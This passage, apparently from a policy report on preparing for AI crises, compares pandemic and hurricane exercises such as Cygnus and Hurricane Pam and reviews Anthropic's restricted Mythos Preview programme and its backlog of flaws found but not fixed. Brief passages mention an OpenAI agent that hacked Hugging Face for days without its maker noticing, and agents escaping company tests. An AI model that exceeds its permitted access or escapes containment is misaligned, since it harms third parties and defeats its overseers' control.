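Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting agreements in advance, in separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis. They also recommend private channels between governments, and emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined beforehand. Their example of a ready draft is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The proposal had existed for years before countries were willing to agree, which helped them reach the Kigali Amendment of 2016 relatively quickly.

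Crises do occasionally create mechanisms. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* describes a system that aid agencies developed after the poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. It puts a lead agency in charge of each sector, such as shelter or health. But the system came too late for the people the tsunami hit, so even this exception supports building mechanisms early.

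If the claim is broadly right, an AI disaster will mostly strengthen whoever already has staff and legal powers, which today often means security agencies. One reader of the memo predicted that after a wave of AI-enabled hacking, politicians would try to ban open-weight models and treat the whole matter as a security problem. Groups that worry mainly about misaligned AI might then find that Congress was paying attention to AI but debating a different problem.

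### Thirty years of "day after" exercises

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, answered Curi's report within a week. Lawson argues that the companies are repeating a script from American cybersecurity policy. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. Journalists then report the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it. Lawson compares the exercises to marketing, since they tell a story that the company wants a particular audience, in this case Congress, to hear. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) similarly argues that warnings of human extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is.

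The name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had helped change his view of such a war. RAND then used the name for a series of exercises. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the first, which the US Air Force commissioned. Teams had to recommend policies after someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a third country.

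The cyber version followed in 1995, when RAND ran it six times between January and June for a Pentagon office, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. In the scenario, set in 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while computer and communication systems fail in the United States and elsewhere, apparently because of attacks from abroad and by American groups opposed to intervention. In March 1996, about 60 people took part in a sequel for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and suggested research that would make the country's information systems safer.

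Later exercises sometimes became public entertainment. In February 2010, CNN televised one called Cyber ShockWave, in which a malicious program spread between mobile phones and eventually disrupted essential services.

RAND's records support part of Lawson's criticism. RAND wanted to help build a national consensus on strategy, and its report discusses the need to educate policymakers quickly. The AI companies have much the same aim for Congress. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that players took the threat more seriously the more they learned and debated. The exercise may have taught them something, or it may only have persuaded them. The press also behaved as Lawson describes. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Worries About Growing Threat Of 'Cyberwar' in Information Age* retold the scenario with crashing planes and trains and a paralysed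 American military.

Other parts of the record don't fit the script. Molander and colleagues called the threat "largely a hypothetical problem" and thought commercial developers might fix the weaknesses themselves. The players did not want to overreact, and one of their main recommendations was to find out how vulnerable the country was. None of them supported seizing control of the media or the internet, although officials who feared mass panic might be expected to. They worried instead that a president would struggle to keep public support for a response when nobody was sure what had happened.

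### Panic and political anger

*Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects strong evidence from real disasters against the idea that people panic. The day after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, employees of the city's 12 banks gathered in one branch and began making payments. When a blackout cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada in 2003, New Yorkers directed traffic themselves. On 11 September 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation that volunteers organised on the spot.

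Expecting panic can also do harm. Before the Second World War, military planners predicted that bombing would paralyse whole societies. Fear of such bombing contributed to Britain's reluctance to confront Hitler sooner. According to one study that Lawson cites, excessive precautions against panic during the war weakened the bonds between people more than the bombing did. A company that rehearses for panic might therefore withhold facts that customers need to protect themselves.

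However, the AI companies were reportedly preparing for a revolt against their industry, and people who stay calm in a disaster can still be furious with whoever caused it. The evacuation of Manhattan on September 11 was orderly, but within two years the United States had gone to war twice. Research on crowd behavior is little help in predicting how Congress would vote six weeks after a disaster. The companies' assumption of a revolt is therefore more plausible than Lawson's comparison suggests.

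The forecast of a catastrophe is harder to judge. Experts have warned of devastating cyberattacks for decades, but the damage has so far fallen well short of their scenarios. Lawson adds that the United States is now at war with Iran and that cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. Recent crimes involving AI also look more like theft than catastrophe. Curi describes a hacker who used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea.

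But AI may be changing what attackers can do. The models that broke into Hugging Face took hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to accounts collected in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A record of failed predictions from before such systems existed is a weaker guide now than it was in 2011.

The warnings also come from outside the AI laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 other companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in an August 2026 open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare. Some of them, such as Microsoft, sell security products and may gain from the alarm, but the letter's advice to secure critical infrastructure is useful whatever their motives.

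Lawson doesn't reject preparation. The October article says contingency plans are important even though nobody knows the future, and that political scientists have been making wargames more rigorous. The 2011 paper says governments should prepare to limit the effects of a large cyberattack. The dispute is therefore mostly about what an exercise is for and who gets to check it. RAND published its 1995 scenario and the players' reactions, so critics can still examine them 30 years later. The AI companies could do the same, and they would be more convincing if some of the policies they drafted would cost them money.

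### What a political playbook can hold

An organisation can write statements, collect phone numbers and draft laws before a crisis, but the law it needs will depend on the cause. As an illustration, the table pairs three possible causes of the same bank and internet outage with measures a group might have ready.

| Cause of the outage | A draft that would help | A draft that would miss the cause |
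|---|---|---|
| AI agents escaped from a company's tests | Rules for isolating and monitoring tests | Limits on releasing open-weight models |
| A criminal used a company's model through an ordinary account | Identity checks for customers | Rules for tests inside companies |
| A criminal ran a downloaded open-weight model | Money and technicians to repair exposed systems | A switch that lets AI companies turn off their models |

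The draft to watch most closely is a bill requiring an off switch for advanced AI. Curi reports that such a bill has support from both parties and some of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. If someone used an open-weight model in an attack, Congress could pass the bill within days, but the attacker's copy would keep working. Like the invasion of Iraq, the bill would be a prepared response that didn't address the cause of the attack. Each draft in a playbook should therefore list the facts that would make it the wrong choice.

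Rehearsed messages can reduce harm directly. During WannaCry, some hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. A prepared warning with a list of recipients might have kept some of those systems running. Chatham House recommends tabletop exercises in which people practise explaining a crisis to the public, which could expose gaps in such a list.

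But WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and many organisations, including parts of the health service, had not installed the patch. A better statement would not have unlocked any files. An independent researcher stopped the program from spreading by buying a web address.

An AI company could have an approved statement and contacts in Congress ready and still not know that it needed them. People familiar with the Hugging Face investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice its agent's hacking, which went on for days, until after the FBI had been notified.

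## Pandemic and hurricane exercises that were followed by the real event

The catastrophe that AI executives rehearsed in 2026 has not happened, so nobody can check their plans against it. Pandemic and hurricane planners have been able to compare their plans with real events. Britain and the United States both ran large influenza exercises before COVID-19, and officials in Louisiana practised for the flooding of New Orleans 13 months before Hurricane Katrina.

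| | Exercise Cygnus | Crimson Contagion | Hurricane Pam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18–20 October 2016 | 13–16 August 2019 | 16–23 July 2004 |
| Participants | More than 950 people, from 13 UK government departments, the health service, local responders and six prisons | 19 US federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals | More than 300 people, from 15 federal and 20 state agencies and 13 parishes |
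| Imagined disaster | Influenza infects up to half the UK population and causes 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths | A new bird flu makes 110 million Americans ill | A slow Category 3 hurricane floods New Orleans and kills 67,000 people |
| Real event | COVID-19, just over three years later | COVID-19, five months later | Katrina, 29 August 2005 |

If the response to a disaster goes badly even though people rehearsed for it, there are four likely causes:

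- The scenario was wrong, so players never faced the decisions that the real event required.
- The exercise revealed a problem, but nobody fixed it.
- A plan existed, but people didn't use it.
- The capacity was missing. A plan that relies on buses fails if there are no drivers.

A better exercise can correct a wrong scenario or get people used to a plan, but fixing problems and building capacity require money and authority after the exercise ends. The causes also overlap, because capacity is often missing when officials have ignored an earlier warning about the shortage.

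### Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

Cygnus was more realistic than RAND's two-hour meetings. Most participants worked where they normally would in a pandemic and contacted one another by phone and email. Over three days they prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's centre for managing national crises, and ministers chaired two of them. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it.

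Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, judged the command structure sound but found that plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The national strategy, written in 2011, referred to some organisations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care services could look after them. Participants also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment without any evidence of how the public would react.

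The exercise report drew 22 lessons, 14 of which were still incomplete by June 2020, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry. In February 2017, a committee of ministers wanted officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began work the next month, but its work plan left out all three. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, while officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

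The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* gives a more favourable account, in which actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". Both accounts can be true, because an official can take an action forward without finishing it. One finished item was a draft law for an influenza pandemic. According to a government statement of October 2020 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2020), the draft gave ministers proposals they could adapt quickly for COVID-19. This is a good example of a government using whatever is ready in a crisis, as advocates of AI playbooks expect.

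Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The difference between influenza and a coronavirus was only part of the problem. Cygnus started in week seven, after the period in which a country might still contain an outbreak, so nobody practised containment. No UK exercise had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. If officials had acted on all 22 lessons, Britain would have had better plans for overwhelmed hospitals and care homes, but probably still no system for testing the population.

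In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, Britain rehearsed for a deadly coronavirus, MERS, in Exercise Alice. In the scenario, an outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed isolating people in hotels and asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before. They wanted a plan for expanding testing, a briefing on South Korea, and a plan comparing the pros and cons of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the exercise's 12 actions to anyone, and nobody finished the briefing or the quarantine plan.

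Exercise Alice had the more suitable disease and Exercise Cygnus the more suitable scale. Officials could easily have looked at the two together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic, but according to Hallett, nobody at the health department or Public Health England did.

After MERS, South Korea built more hospital capacity and a network of public and private laboratories, and it detected and isolated COVID-19 cases quickly in January 2020. The MERS outbreak, in which it quarantined about 17,000 people, may have made the spending easier to justify than any exercise could have.

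Secrecy also limited what Cygnus and Alice could achieve. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The association representing local councils got the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and it did not learn about Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

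### Crimson Contagion and the five months before COVID-19

The American exercise tested a response led by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead of FEMA, the agency that normally manages disasters. Earlier responses to swine flu, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country needed to prepare for HHS to lead. In the scenario, as HuffPost describes it, tourists spread a new influenza from China, and a pandemic was declared 47 days after the first outbreak.

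HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. HHS and FEMA kept information in separate computer systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House. States didn't know how to request supplies and questioned why federal officials turned down some requests.

Money and manufacturing were harder problems. HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared, and disaster relief funds would probably be unavailable. The United States could not make enough masks, syringes, vaccines or other medical supplies for a severe pandemic, and it could not count on imports because other countries would want the same things.

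Much of this happened again within months, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals ran short of masks, and states bid against one another for equipment. Congress approved its first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, in early March 2020, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case. Later that month FEMA took over coordinating the response from HHS. One forecast was too pessimistic, because President Trump declared an emergency under the disaster relief law on 13 March, which made some federal disaster money available.

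HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reports that the Trump administration took little action on many of the exercise's lessons. The final report is dated January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States, so officials who waited for it had no time left to prepare. Starting the day after the exercise would have given them about five months. That was enough time to agree on who was in charge and give states a standard form for requesting supplies, but hardly enough to build a mask industry.

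Choosing influenza did much less harm in the American exercise than in Britain. The American exercise mostly tested how agencies would pay for, obtain and distribute what they needed. Mask shortages and disputes over who leads are much the same whichever respiratory virus causes them, so the findings remained relevant when the disease turned out to be different.

### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

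Pam's planners knew the hazard well. New Orleans lies partly below sea level, and a hurricane had narrowly missed it in 1998. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's investigation of Katrina, Louisiana asked FEMA to fund a plan in August 2000. The money for the exercise was not approved until March 2004, and officials had to spend it by the end of September.

Planners usually write a plan and then test it, but Louisiana's officials had only six weeks, so they used the exercise to write the plan. FEMA thought their proposal cost too much, so they cut six subjects, including evacuation before the storm, which other studies and local plans already covered. Two weeks after the workshops, a contractor had turned the notes into a 120-page draft.

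Responders used parts of this draft a year later. FEMA distributed copies as Katrina approached, and the contractor's planners joined the federal and state operations centres to remind officials what they had agreed. The draft included plans for temporary medical sites where staff could examine rescued people and decide who needed treatment. Planners were still refining this part on 24 August 2005, five days before landfall. The sites proved very useful when hospitals filled up.

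Under the rescue plan, crews would carry people from flooded areas to the nearest high ground, and vehicles would then take them to the medical sites. Crews saved thousands of people this way, but no vehicles came to some of the drop-off points, and people waited there for days without food or water.

Officials had known they needed vehicles. A study published in 2002 estimated that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. At a workshop in July 2005, participants worked out that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in position 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. They reported that transport planning was less than 10% done. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and no level of government made the necessary arrangements. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before landfall. By then, the buses should already have been in position.

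FEMA postponed a follow-up workshop in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the more than $1.5 million it eventually committed to the project. The Senate investigators thought Louisiana should have considered paying for the travel. Holding the workshop on time would have given officials most of a year to find drivers, though they had done little about the problem since 2002.

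The scenario predicted far too many deaths, since Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. This did little harm, because Pam was right about what responders would have to do. The contractor's president, who had an obvious interest in the exercise being seen as a success, told the Senate that it had helped save lives. Most participants also found the drafts useful, and the investigation's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, credits the drafts with some success. The House Select Committee was harsher about the wider response, which it said relied on "one-size-fits-all plans" despite clear warnings.

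### Where each response failed

| Possible cause | Britain and COVID-19 | United States and COVID-19 | New Orleans and Katrina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenario | A major cause. Nobody practised containing an outbreak | A minor cause | A minor cause for the rescue, though Pam left out evacuation before the storm |
| Problem found but not fixed | A major cause | Partly a cause. There was time to settle who was in charge | A major cause. Nobody arranged the buses |
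| Plan not used | The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy, which was outdated and hard to adapt | Existing plans didn't set out how the government would be organised with HHS in charge | Partly a cause. The day before landfall, FEMA staff found tasks in the draft that nobody had started |
| Capacity missing | A major cause. Britain had no system for mass testing and little spare capacity in hospitals or social care | A major cause. Factories could not make enough masks and other supplies | A major cause. The city had too few qualified drivers |

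Capacity was missing in all three cases, and officials knew about at least part of the shortage beforehand, even for testing in Britain. In January 2017 Public Health England acknowledged that laboratory capacity might run short in a future outbreak, but it took no steps before COVID-19 to make a rapid expansion possible. It considered testing a few hundred people to be large-scale. Another exercise could have repeated the warning, but it would not have paid for the laboratories.

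These cases are a biased sample, because investigators study disasters that went badly, and in hindsight it is easy to pick out the warnings that mattered from the many that officials receive. Hallett believes Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on what its exercises found. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the pandemic would have gone if it had.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

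*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) is a review of research on tabletop exercises for emergencies with many casualties. It covers 13 studies, selected from 2,441 screened records. Where the number of participants was clear, the studies had between 12 and 230 each.

| What researchers measured | Number of studies, out of 13 |
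|---|---|
| Participants' opinion of the exercise | 10 |
| What participants learned, from tests or their own ratings | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Participants' later behaviour at work | 2 |
| Changes in an organisation or its results | 3 |

Most of this research therefore measures how people felt, what they knew or how they performed during the exercise. Only one of the 13 studies was a randomised trial, which gave 83 paramedic students in Thailand a 40-minute exercise and tested their knowledge again a week later. That test can't show how they would cope with a disaster several years later. Prashanth and colleagues cite an earlier review of 70 studies of tabletop simulation in medical emergencies, which also mainly reported participants' reactions and learning.

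In public health, too, research on how exercises affect real emergencies is underdeveloped, according to Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025). In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, they found 15 relevant studies, ten of which described and evaluated a single exercise.

Some evaluations mostly measure participants' confidence. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed they were better prepared after a tabletop exercise. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* found that staff rated themselves as more ready for an outbreak, but did not check whether they changed how they worked.

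Confidence can be harmful if it replaces follow-up work. Matt Hancock, who became Britain's health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the existence of the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had reassured him, but the board did not meet for a year of his tenure.

The best evidence that an exercise helped in a real emergency comes from the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and left 116 needing hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health workers in the city had taken part in two exercises, a tabletop discussion with 108 participants and a real-time rehearsal of a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Both used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals.

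*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to the Manchester attack, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. In interviews, they described following the plan they had just practised and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises. They also thought it mattered that the practice was recent.

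This evidence is weaker than the "strong objective evidence" Skryabina and colleagues call it, because their main measures were the responders' own opinions, given months after the attack. People were not randomly assigned to the exercises, so those who took part may already have been better prepared. The research team also included staff from the Public Health England department that runs exercises for the health service.

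Still, it makes sense that the exercises helped in Manchester, because the scenario was close to the real attack, the city already had hospitals and ambulances, and staff mainly lacked practice with a new plan. A one-day exercise can provide that practice, but it could not have provided the testing laboratories Britain needed or the bus drivers New Orleans needed.

The evidence for scenario planning is thinner. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most of the literature asserts that the method works but rarely shows how its steps lead to particular outcomes. Oliver (2023), in *Scenario Planning*, calls the evidence that organisations successfully build scenario work into their strategies "tenuous". The European Environment Agency assembled 52 studies that evaluate scenario planning and still wanted a broader evidence base. The role-play experiments in section 3 could compare forecasts with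 real decisions, but they tested how well people predict other people's decisions, not how well they handle a crisis of their own.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The failures of follow-up happened because officials had other urgent work, nobody was responsible for the tasks, and small sums of money were hard to find. These causes had little to do with viruses or floods, so similar failures are likely after AI exercises. An AI exercise would have the same problems if it ended with a list of recommendations addressed to the whole government. It could avoid some of them if each task had a named owner, a deadline and a budget before the participants left.

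Unclear authority is probably an even greater danger with AI. HHS at least had a formal instruction to lead a pandemic response. If AI agents attacked hospitals, the necessary information and powers would be split among health officials, security agencies and several private companies. Planners can find out who could give orders to whom without knowing what the next AI model will be able to do.

The comparison with pandemics and hurricanes is less reassuring because AI changes faster. Public Health England finished its report on Exercise Cygnus nine months after the event. A hurricane plan is still mostly valid after nine months, but the AI systems in a scenario may be out of date.

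The comparison is weakest where planners relied on long records. Pam's planners could map which streets would flood and estimate how many people had no car, and from that work out roughly how many buses they needed. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI ability that has never existed. Attackers, unlike hurricanes, can also change their methods in response to a defence. Britain chose the wrong scenario even with a century of pandemics to learn from, so AI planners should expect to do so more often. They could replay the same crisis with one important fact changed, for example with an open-weight model instead of one that its maker can withdraw.

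AI planners have an advantage over hurricane planners because a company can delay a model's release. Players can't use this advantage in an exercise that begins after the attack, just as players in Cygnus had no chance to contain the virus. RAND's Robot Insurgency and its European exercise both begin that late. Some exercises should start several weeks earlier, when a company has a worrying test result but has not yet decided whether to release the model.

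## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability, April 2026

Anthropic's tests showed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Selected organisations would instead use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme.

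### Nine weeks of restricted access

Project Glasswing started with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of the model and promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

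In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also said it had not released a model like this because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic was widening the programme in early June, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*.

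On 9 June, 18 days after the update, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its safeguards send high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to mythos.one, a website about the models. Trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous model, and in May that a release would follow "in the near future". A software company planning its repairs could hardly have guessed from that phrase how soon the release would come.

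The restricted period lasted 63 days. By convention, people who find a flaw give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. A company that learned of a flaw on 7 April would have had until 6 July, almost four weeks after the general release. During those weeks, users depended on Anthropic's safeguards as well as the repairs.

### What "seven months ahead" means

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting a known one. Its seven-month estimate applies only to exploitation and has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

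Epoch AI collected about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, and combined each model's results into one score. It plotted the scores against time and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The number of months ahead is

(model's score − score the trend predicts for that date) ÷ points the trend gains per month.

Suppose the trend predicts a score of 130 for April 2026 and rises by 2 points a month, and the new model scores 144 (these numbers are invented). The model is 14 points above the trend, which puts it 7 months ahead (14/2), so the trend would have reached 144 in November 2026. Epoch AI's interval would put that date between July 2026 and May 2027.

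The result depends on the slope of the trend as well as on the model's score. If the trend rose by 3 points a month, the same 14 points would amount to less than five months of progress. One benchmark contains 898 flaws, but its creators estimated that a model could exploit only 60–70% of them in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50% or more led to much the same conclusion.

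Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but not necessarily seven months ahead of competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself two or three months ahead of the trend. Some people thought the two models were about equal, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. To estimate how long defenders have before a rival catches up, planners need to look at the rivals as well as the trend line.

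Some observers saw the jump coming, at least in part. IAPS, a policy research group, notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already brought a notable jump in February. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that developers' renewed ability to build larger models effectively did. thezvi still thinks the model crossed a threshold that made Glasswing necessary. Whether or not Mythos broke the trend, a bank that had made no preparations would have been in the same position.

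The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws that entered public records was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because people and AI tools had already examined its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

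When AI models get better at exploiting known flaws, leaving a published flaw unrepaired becomes more dangerous, even if nobody gets better at finding new ones. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to install repairs much faster.

### The first days and weeks

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about the model. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett also said this, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026): "Those bankers were in town for meetings that day".

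The meeting looks improvised. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis of the meeting, proposes a procedure for such meetings, which suggests that officials had no suitable one to follow. Improvising worked well enough for a briefing, but it would have been riskier if the officials had needed the banks to do something difficult that afternoon, such as disconnecting a shared payment system.

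The speed also depended on Anthropic, which had been discussing the model with American officials. In the response-time calculation from section 1, the company detected the jump and then told the government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that no regulator had forced Anthropic to hold the model back. Another developer might have released the model or kept quiet about it.

Britain was better prepared to check the developer's claims about how dangerous the model was, so ministers did not have to rely on them. The AI Security Institute had been tracking AI's hacking abilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute confirmed that the model was a step up, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at one of these simulations, and no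 other model had succeeded at it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The advice was useful, but it did not give an organisation with two technicians any more staff.

Most infrastructure operators would benefit later, once their suppliers had issued fixes and they had installed them. Apart from JPMorganChase, the named launch partners were technology companies and a software foundation. None of the partners runs hospitals, water supplies or power stations.

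| Action | Existing plan or improvised? |
|---|---|
| Britain tests the model | Existing. The testing programme began in 2023 |
| Anthropic reports flaws privately to software makers | Existing. The 90-day convention is long established |
| Anthropic gives selected defenders early access | Largely improvised. It formed Glasswing after seeing what this model could do |
| The Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn the banks | Apparently improvised, around another meeting |
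| Volunteers and companies repair thousands of flaws at once | Existing repair procedures, but too few people for the volume |

The early-access scheme has since become a standing arrangement. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The company will therefore already have a scheme in place if another model makes a similar jump.

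### Finding outran fixing

By May, Anthropic thought the hard part was checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. It keeps a public count of flaws in open-source software, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
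| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers, in some cases without an outside check | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a repair | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a less favourable count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity found that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had reached the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. The larger number is probably the better guide to how many repairs exist, but even by that count, seven out of eight reported flaws have no repair.

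VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the ledger with the 8 September version. In eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 would take almost 50 years. This forecast is too pessimistic because the "fixed" label misses many repairs, but it gives some idea of the imbalance between findings and fixes.

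A rough calculation shows why 90 days wasn't enough. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. Anthropic found in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. A project that repaired seven or eight such flaws one at a time would need about 15 weeks, or 105 days. Some projects can work on several at once, and minor flaws may take less time, but some projects received far more than eight reports. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly.

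Companies repairing their own software did better. Customers of another Anthropic tool, which used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies changing code they controlled, while open-source repairs usually have to wait for volunteers. The public count also omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. It would therefore be unfair to call all of Glasswing a failure because of the backlog in shared open-source software, although much of the world's software relies on those shared components.

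In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. The service lets maintainers ask for scans and sort through the results themselves, which shifts work from Anthropic's checkers to the maintainers. By November, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports. Of the 34 public reports, 19 described no real flaw, 6 described minor flaws and 9 were still pending. Anthropic's official confirmation rate of 94% covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about a sixth of the total.

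Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet conclude in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that AI can't yet take over the repairs without close supervision. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. Both models had low success rates, and their repairs often left some ways to exploit a flaw or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult cases don't show how AI would do on routine repairs, and the researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software. But a faulty repair can leave people believing that a flaw is gone, so somebody has to check the repairs.

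With hindsight, Anthropic put too little of its money into helping people review and fix the reported flaws. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. Partners could use some of the credits to write repairs, but credits can't pay a volunteer to take a month off work and go through the reports.

Garrity is harsher and doubts that the danger was real. VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and advertises its own product in the same article. The low number is also hard to interpret, because the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or private reporting and early repairs may have kept criminals from using them. The number of duplicates in the ledger is more informative. It rose from two to 1,670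 in the same eight weeks because other people were finding the same flaws independently. This weakens the claim that only a model like Mythos could find them, but it also means attackers might not need such a model.

### From the August warning to the autumn attacks

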